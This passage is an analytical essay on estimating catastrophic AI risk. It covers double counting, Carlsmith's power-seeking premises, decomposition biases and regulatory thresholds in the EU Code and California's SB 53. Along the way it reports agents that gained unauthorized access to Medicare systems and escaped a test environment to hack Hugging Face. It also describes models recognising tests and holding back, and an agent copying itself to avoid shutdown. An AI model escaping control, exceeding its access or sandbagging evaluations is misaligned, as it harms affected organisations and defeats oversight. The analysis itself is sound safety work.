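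The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the size of a risk. "Exposure to toxic content" has 8% of the entries and competitive dynamics has 1%, but this doesn't mean toxic content is eight times as dangerous, because the shares depend on which topics people write about and how finely they divide them. Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. Even so, they suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address risks attributed to human decisions, and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. Many incidents would need both. The Medicare breach, for example, involved weak monitoring and an agent that gained unauthorized access, so it could be attributed to either human decisions or the AI system.

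The best defence of such a catalogue is that it is meant for finding risks, which doesn't require adding them up. The documents in the database cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covers more than 20, so a company that relied on a single list would probably overlook something. A missing entry could leave a serious hazard unexamined, which is worse than losing a minute to a duplicate entry. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the subdomains as a checklist during design reviews, and a checklist still works when its items overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs people who want to know which risks matter most to a separate survey of experts.

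This defence is convincing for the database as it stands, but it fails when a company copies the entries into a risk register, scores each one and reports the total.

### What Ord's estimate for AI covers

Double counting can also happen with a single estimate, if it's unclear which scenarios the estimate includes. Ord's estimate for AI, about 1 in 10, is for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on his book, lists five kinds of catastrophe that this might cover:

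- AI systems don't even try to do what their operators want, and perhaps seize power.
- Systems try to do what their operators want but make catastrophic mistakes.
- Systems faithfully serve operators who are malicious or hungry for power.
- Systems follow the values that people think they hold, but not the ones they would hold after reflection.
- Systems do their jobs but make the world less stable, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence.

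Ord mostly discusses the first kind. He mentions a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems as "other threats", but doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. The estimate may cover all five kinds, or only some of them, with the rest either negligible in his view or substantial but not estimated separately.

Anyone who wants to add another estimate to Ord's 10% needs to know which risks his figure includes and why it leaves others out. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a dictator will use obedient AI systems to take permanent control of the world, and adds this to Ord's 10%. If Ord's figure already includes such cases, the analyst has counted them twice. If Ord thought the risk was substantial but left it out because he hadn't estimated it, 15% is a reasonable total, provided that the two catastrophes can't both happen.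 If he thought the risk was negligible, the analyst disagrees with him and should say so. This last possibility seems the least likely, because Ord's table has a separate row even for a risk of one in a billion.

Ord's table also has a row for "other anthropogenic risks", which he puts at 1 in 50. It includes "dystopian scenarios", so a permanent dictatorship that relied on AI could belong in that row rather than the AI one. The rows add up to about 19%, whereas Ord's total is one in six, or about 17%. Overlaps and shared causes would make the total smaller than the sum, but rounding could too. Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so a gap this small doesn't show whether he corrected for overlap.

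Final outcomes can overlap in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation could both happen. An analyst who added the chance of collapse to the chance of extinction would double-count futures in which civilisation collapses and the survivors later die out.

### A test for adding two risks

Before adding two risks from a list, an analyst can ask four questions.

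1. Do both figures measure the same thing over the same period? A 50% chance of an AI race and a 10% chance of an AI takeover have no useful sum, because the race is a condition that could contribute to the takeover.
2. Could a single event count as both? If so, the analyst should redefine the risks so that it can't, or subtract the overlap.
3. If the figures are probabilities, could both events happen? If they couldn't, the analyst can add the probabilities. If they could, the sum is the expected number of events, and the chance of at least one is the sum minus the chance of both. A shared cause changes the chance of both.
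4. If the figures are expected losses, would the two events together cost exactly as much as they would separately? If so, the analyst can add the figures even if the events share a cause.

The company with two kinds of agent failure shows why the last question matters. If each failure costs $10 million, the expected loss is 0.42 × $10 million, or $4.2 million a year, whether or not the failures are linked. But if having both in one year would drive away customers and cost $50 million in total, the expected loss is $6.6 million, and adding the separate figures underestimates it. For deaths in very large catastrophes, the sum tends to be too high, because a person who dies in an engineered pandemic can't also die in an AI takeover.

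## Whether breaking a risk into steps improves the estimate

Adding up the entries on a list is one way to build a large estimate from smaller ones. Scenario modellers instead multiply the probabilities along a chain of events. Both methods assume that people judge small questions better than large ones. For example, a security engineer may have no useful opinion on the chance of an AI takeover, but may know fairly well how often companies notice that an agent has exceeded its permissions.

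The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence gives a psychological reason for splitting problems up. Most people can keep only about seven things in working memory at a time, so they struggle to multiply 46 by 78 in their heads but can do it easily on paper. Writing out the parts also lets colleagues find mistakes.

Critics reply that splitting a question can change the answer without any new evidence. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when an analyst divides it into different ways it could happen, and may give it a lower one when it is divided into steps that must all happen.

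Whether splitting helps also depends on how much easier the parts are to estimate. Suppose direct guesses at a quantity are typically wrong by a factor of 10, but guesses at each of its three parts are typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product of the three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8, only slightly better than the direct guess. With six parts and the same typical error for each, these factors rise to about 5.5 and 64. Further splitting is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the parts easier to estimate.

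### Missing branches and longer lists

A list of alternatives can mislead people who don't allow for what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

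If the missing branches accounted for 40 cars, say, the second group should have put 40 more cars under "all other problems". But both the mechanics and students put too few there, so the causes still on the page looked more common than they were.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three possible reasons why people underestimate the "everything else" branch of a fault tree: they don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree they are given. The first was the main reason, and the second made the problem worse. An analyst who models five attack scenarios and adds a line for "everything else" could easily make the same mistake.

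In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) offer the general explanation that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge the longer version more probable. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

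Doctors in one study also gave a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them were named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second gave the same possibilities, now split into the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

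In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. All four were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

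If a team asks a different expert about each of seven takeover scenarios and adds up the answers, the total could be too high for the same reason, even if the scenarios don't overlap. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, that could mean asking each expert to divide 100% among all the takeover scenarios and several specific ways a takeover might not happen.

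Listing examples of an outcome can raise or lower its estimated probability, depending on which examples are chosen. When psychologists listed only unlikely causes of natural death, students gave the list a lower probability than the plain phrase "death from a natural cause".

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

Adding a step to a story can only make it less probable, but people often judge the longer story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

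The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The suspension happens whenever both events happen, so the second figure should not be higher. Students made the same error about natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

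Tversky and Kahneman argue that a plausible cause makes a story more coherent, and that people mistake coherence for probability. This is a good reason to distrust the overall impression a detailed takeover scenario leaves. A reader who learns how an AI system hides its aims, recruits allies and cuts off communications may find the takeover more believable with each detail, even though each one makes that particular story less likely.

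Considering the parts of a risk separately helps people estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because that group is part of the first.

| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
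|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Students first estimate the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Students estimate numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

These results show that splitting a question can make people's answers more consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate. A person's estimates could be consistent and still all be ten times too high. Most of these experiments have no known true value to check the answers against. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates are an exception only because hospitals keep records of heart attacks.

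### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known step-by-step estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. Its argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise in the argument would be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

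| Premise | Nearest layer | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Factor | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Factor | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Factor | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Scenario | 65% | 14% |
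| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Scenario | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Outcome | 95% | 5.1% |

Mechanisms mainly serve as reasons for the probabilities. For example, Carlsmith considers the third premise more likely if developers select systems for good scores on a measurable task without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. He gives the premise a probability of only 40%, partly because testing might expose many problems before release and companies have reasons to avoid systems they can't trust.

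He also gave reasons to doubt the other premises. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work, which would weaken the incentives to build systems that plan. Smaller accidents might lead people to act before the damage reached $1 trillion. Even damage on that scale, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of humans losing control.

These reasons are more useful than the final estimate of 5% because a critic can see where to object. They also make the estimate easier to update. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that a reader in 2026 may consider the first two premises settled. Setting both to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

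An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can't be more reliable than the judgements that go into it. Carlsmith warned from the start that his overall estimate was unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

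### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects to arguments of this form. He argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, and calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

Breaking a risk into steps can make the estimate too low, partly because people hesitate to assign probabilities close to 100%. Suppose an event is certain, but an analyst divides it into ten steps and cautiously gives each a 90% probability. The product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 steps, the same caution would give about 12%.

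People may also ignore the earlier steps when they estimate a later one. Someone who estimates Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, despite any warnings. Governments and companies in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than those in an average future. Someone who pictures an average future instead will give too low a probability, repeating the mistake of treating failures with a shared cause as independent.

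Finally, the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false, because the chain covers only one set of routes to catastrophe. For instance, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. He calls his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for the other routes. But he thinks the premises capture his main uncertainties, and he would be much less worried if one of them turned out to be false. He also points out that a short argument can leave steps unstated. The chance of catastrophe still depends on whether people can build such systems and whether anyone can stop them, even if someone who guesses it directly never considers those questions separately.

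Carlsmith checked whether the number of premises had affected his answer by writing a version with three. He gave 65% to the systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises matters little, because he already knew the first answer and deliberately kept his figures consistent, as he acknowledges. A better test would give the two versions to different people, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their two forecasts.

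Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more basic objection to Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default, and that several things have to go right to prevent it. For example, developers might have to find a way to align AI, every leading company might have to use it, governments might have to stop anyone who refuses, and all this might have to happen in time. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is 41%, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%.

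Carlsmith also restated his premises as reasons for optimism, but this doesn't answer Soares. Any one piece of good news is still enough to avoid the catastrophe in Carlsmith's restated version, whereas people need all of them in Soares's. Rewording the premises can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how the world works. Soares's structure can also mislead. An analyst who listed 20 things that have to go right and gave each a 90% chance would conclude that catastrophe was 88% likely, only because the list was long.

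### Changing the structure of the model

People who accept most of an argument can still divide it into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same ground as Carlsmith but uses other claims, including that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The review also separates having misaligned goals from seeking power to achieve them, which Carlsmith combines. If experts gave each claim a probability and multiplied the probabilities within each version, the two results might well differ.

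A model may also leave something out. Carlsmith's chain doesn't track when events happen, apart from its 2070 deadline, so it doesn't represent the possibility that people solve alignment after dangerous systems appear but before those systems cause a catastrophe. One modeller tested how much this matters by reworking the chain to include the time until each of three events: a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Whichever came first determined the outcome.

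The modeller took the probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would come a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. The simulation drew different dates in each of thousands of runs, so the solution sometimes came first. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although the modeller kept the probability of each step fixed.

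Changing the structure therefore reduced the estimated risk by almost a third. Part of that reduction was offset by a higher chance of unrelated disasters, so the total risk fell by less than 3.1 percentage points. The model also assumes that people solve alignment in a single step that eliminates the danger, which is probably too optimistic. The reduction depends on having several decades to find a solution. If the next three years are as dangerous as Christiano thinks, there is much less time for a solution or an unrelated disaster to come first.

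Debates about AI risk often focus on whether a particular probability should be 40% or 60%. The race suggests that modellers should spend at least as much effort deciding which events to include and in what order they can happen. Soares's structural change raises the estimate and the race lowers it, so an analyst can't correct for structural errors by always adjusting in the same direction.

### What the workshop found

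The experts at the risk modelling workshop, whose conclusions Jackson and colleagues published, were concerned about both the structure of risk models and the numbers in them. They noted that modellers can cover only a small part of what might go wrong, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. People can still use such a figure to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

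The total probability of the scenarios in a model is a lower bound on the overall risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. They might be, because people tend to overestimate the probability of possibilities that have been described to them in detail. When a model leaves out some scenarios and overestimates others, nobody can tell from the total which error is larger.

The participants also doubted that more detail would help while there is so little evidence. A model with many branches can look accurate even when its result depends heavily on a few poorly supported guesses. More detail also creates more pairs of quantities that might be correlated. A model with *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

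Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI system that gets better at writing malicious software will probably also get better at helping attackers avoid detection. But estimating all 45 correlations would require a further judgement for each, and the uncertainty in those judgements could outweigh the benefit of including the correlations. A simpler model with a wide range may more accurately reflect what experts know.

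They prefer several simpler models to one very detailed one. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so it is not obvious how to weight them. But the models may still support the same decision. Suppose one model estimates that a type of cyberattack causes $50 million in losses a year and another estimates $2 billion, but in both, faster software updates would prevent more of the damage than staff training would. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which total is more accurate.

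Agreement between models is less reassuring if they share assumptions. Ten models that all rely on the same experts, or all omit the same scenario, could agree and all be wrong. Having builders who think about the problem differently therefore matters more than having many models.

### Testing an estimate before the catastrophe

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. There are no such records for an AI catastrophe, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%, and if it is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 99%. Ten safe years would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, although the two differ by a factor of ten.

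Researchers can test parts of a model instead. Suppose a model predicts that access to an AI system raises the proportion of novices who can complete one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. Researchers could randomly give some novices access and compare their success rate with that of the others. If only 15% of those with AI succeed, the modellers should lower the 30% estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the prediction with the result before adding the experimental data to the model, since afterwards the comparison would no longer be an independent test.

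Modellers can also check whether the same inputs most affect the result when different experts supply the numbers. This check can't show that the model is right, because a model that omits the most likely path to disaster could still give stable results.

Forecasters can look for earlier events that would change their estimates of the catastrophe. For example, two forecasters might consider whether, in the next two years, an AI agent will copy itself to outside servers and avoid shutdown for a month.

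| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this happens | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 30% | 5.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 10% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 1% |

In two years they will know whether the agent escaped. If it didn't, the worried forecaster's estimate should halve. If it did, the sceptic's estimate should rise more than fivefold. They would still disagree, but each would have changed their mind by an amount they had committed to in advance. An event that both consider 50% likely but largely unrelated to catastrophe would not help them, even if it were easy to check.

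It is unclear who should make such forecasts. Jackson and colleagues consider "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, but their skill may not extend to technical matters such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack. Language models are cheap and available in any number, but using them is partly circular because they would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. A model that detected the purpose of the questions might also give misleading answers.

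The dispute over decomposition itself is easier to test. Researchers could collect several hundred questions about AI that will have answers within a year, such as whether a certain kind of attack will occur. They could randomly assign forecasters to answer directly, estimate a few steps, or estimate many, and then compare the groups' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

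If the forecasters who used a few steps were consistently the most accurate, that would be a good reason to use the same method for larger risks. The method might still fail for an event with no precedents, even if it worked for events with many. The test would also be less informative about very rare events, since few of them would happen within the year.

How accurate a model has to be depends on its use. A company choosing between two safeguards may need only a rough comparison of their benefits, which an incomplete model can sometimes provide. A regulator who wants to keep risk below a fixed limit needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low, and missing scenarios can make it much too low.

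## Which layer rules and safety thresholds should attach to

Most regulators have avoided making such an estimate by attaching their rules to something easier to measure than risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, attaches a rule to a factor by presuming that a model needs extra scrutiny if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A rule can also apply to a capability, a scenario that a developer must guard against, or an outcome such as a number of deaths.

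### What each kind of rule depends on

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, works if dangerous models nearly always exceed it and harmless ones rarely do. It is easy to apply because companies can count the operations in advance. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, which are only a rough guide to its risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would therefore use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A fixed limit also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, which is below a limit of 10²⁶.

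A capability threshold might require new safeguards once a model can complete a professional-level hacking task unaided. The threshold works if testers can bring out everything the model can do, which is difficult if the model recognises tests and holds back. It also requires that attackers and defences outside the company change little between reviews.

A rule about a scenario names an adversary or an accident and requires the developer to withstand it. Such a rule works if the defences built to meet it also protect against scenarios that nobody named. A rule that listed only attacks by criminals would not have covered the Medicare agent.

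A rule about outcomes can apply before or after the harm. After the harm, a court can count the deaths, but the prospect of a penalty deters a company only if someone can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $50 billion. A rule that applies before the harm has to be a risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of the harm a company may create. Someone has to estimate both to apply the threshold.

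### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses all four layers. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The part on catastrophes is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and which concerns "systemic risk". To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The glossary separates the layers fairly well.

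| Term in the Code | Meaning | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk source | A factor that might produce systemic risk, alone or with others | Factor or mechanism |
| Systemic risk scenario | A scenario in which such a risk might materialise | Scenario |
| Systemic risk modelling | A structured way of working out the pathways to it | The links between layers |
| Systemic risk tier | A tier in a company's own framework that corresponds to a level of systemic risk | None: a level of risk |

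The Code's list of risk sources has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and 13 affordances and features of the context, such as access to tools, the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. The Medicare breach involved at least one of each. The agent had some skill at hacking and showed what the Code calls "lawlessness", acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. It also had internet access, little human oversight and a vulnerable target.

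Companies must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The layers are most clearly separated for loss of control. Misalignment with human intent is a source from which loss of control may emerge, and loss of control is the specified risk, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A misaligned model that engineers can still switch off has therefore not escaped control. A company that considers its model well aligned still has to examine other sources of loss of control, such as self-replication.

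The other three specified risks mix layers. The list of sources includes the ability to persuade people, but the definition of harmful manipulation also includes "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion". The definitions of the weapons and cyber risks include lower barriers for attackers, a change in conditions that can occur without any attack. None of the four definitions specifies an amount of harm. One company could therefore assess manipulation by testing how persuasive its model is, and another by estimating how many voters it might mislead, and both would fit the definition.

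The most important place where the Code mixes layers is in its tiers. The glossary ties each tier to a level of risk, but the operative rules require companies to define tiers by model capabilities, with propensities and risk estimates as optional additions. Capability and risk remain separate layers because companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, explain how their tiers keep it acceptable, and add a safety margin. The link from capability to risk therefore depends on each company's explanation, which can contain little detail because an estimate may be a single word such as "moderate".

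Two exemptions in the Code show why the choice of layer matters. A company can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. It must show that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher, that its scenarios are not materially different, and that no known changes in propensities or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The exemption from protecting a model against theft depends only on capability. It applies if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, even if the weaker model has more dangerous tendencies.

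The Code's security requirements also come closest to a rule about scenarios. Companies must state which attackers their defences should stop, including outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An auditor can hire such a team and see whether it gets in, which is a more definite test than asking whether security is "adequate".

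The experts who led the drafting criticised the compute rule that decides who is covered. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this part of the Act, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capability-based criteria, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

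### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by its outcome. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people. The law took effect in January 2026 and is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

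A large enough harm meets the definition only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. If a model's mistaken advice caused a pension fund to lose $2 billion, the loss would be large enough, but the model would have done none of these three things. Harms that build up over many separate incidents, like those in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, also fall outside the definition.

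Other parts of the law use other layers. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature fixed the size of the harm but not a numerical probability, describing the risk only as "foreseeable and material". Each company decides which capabilities make that harm too likely.

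The definition of a reportable incident in California's AI safety law has already excluded a serious case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed a stricter bill.

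The law's purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Excluding near misses fits poorly with that purpose, because they are much more common than catastrophes and could supply most of the evidence. A high reporting threshold spares a small state office from thousands of trivial reports, but it could have been set lower for intrusions into other organisations' systems.

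The EU Code has such a bar. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Disruptions and breaches have shorter deadlines than deaths, presumably because they can still spread while officials wait. Under a five-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

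### What company frameworks commit to

Most of the detailed thresholds are in the companies' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

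For risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the others between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. xAI's lists five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. This list is the only risk model published in any of the frameworks. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, and none committed to revising its risk models when testers find new ways to misuse a system.

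Some companies do name an amount of harm, but none of them gives the probability that it would accept.

| Document | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
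| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |

A safety threshold without a probability describes an outcome but does not set an acceptable level of risk. A company could accept a 1 in 10 chance of a thousand deaths or refuse a 1 in 10 million chance, and either decision would be consistent with the same threshold.

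Most triggers for action are capabilities. OpenAI has an unusually precise one, which is met when AI speeds up research so much that an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. More often, frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much is meaningful. Companies can also withdraw thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific ones, but the company dropped them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

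Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which also develops the scenario method of risk modelling and helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Their criteria, which they describe as an aspirational benchmark, reflect that method. They scored companies' documents rather than their practices, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% overall, compared with 21% in this assessment. The scored versions are also ageing, and don't include, for example, the policy Anthropic issued in February 2026. The absence of any stated probability is a more reliable finding than the percentages, because checking it takes little judgement.

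### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that companies can test a model before release, when they can still act on the result. But the tests leave out attackers, targets and defences. Risk thresholds take all of these into account and apply to the harm itself. Because they can use the same unit for every danger, they also help a company avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. Their weakness is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable.

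Koessler and colleagues propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its everyday decisions by testing for it.

In the invented cyberattack example from earlier, attackers make 60 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $5 million. Suppose the regulator allows a model to add at most $5 million a year to the expected losses. Suppose also that the chance of success rises to 3% with a model that solves 40% of a hacking benchmark, to 4% with one that solves 60%, and to 6% with one that solves 80%.

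| Benchmark score | Added loss per year | With twice as many groups | With defences that halve every chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| 60% | $6 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| 80% | $12 million | $24 million | $6 million |

In the original conditions, the capability threshold belongs somewhere between 40% and 60%. If the number of groups doubles, even a model that scores 40% adds too much risk. With better defences, a model that scores 60% is acceptable. A company therefore has to recalculate the capability threshold when attackers or defences change, even if the models and the risk threshold stay the same. Few companies are prepared to do so. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the company.

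One objection is that any error in the risk model carries over to the capability threshold. If the true added loss at a score of 40% could be anything from $1 million to $10 million, we can't tell whether that score exceeds the $5 million limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Decisions would also draw on expert judgement and ordinary safety principles, such as having more than one safeguard.

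Companies might also produce low estimates to stay under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the total. However, assessors who see only one step are more likely to ignore what the earlier steps imply.

Others compare AI to electricity, and argue that a developer can't foresee every use of such a general technology or be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already limit how far responsibility extends, and that a regulator could do the same by counting only direct harms. Attacks by a model's users would then count, but hardship among workers replaced by AI would not. This limit makes the threshold workable but excludes the gradual harms that scenario models also leave out.

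Regulators would also have to choose where to set the threshold. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, other industries and countries set limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Many regulators avoid a single limit. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A band like this suits uncertain estimates better, because a small error changes how much a company has to do rather than whether it may operate.

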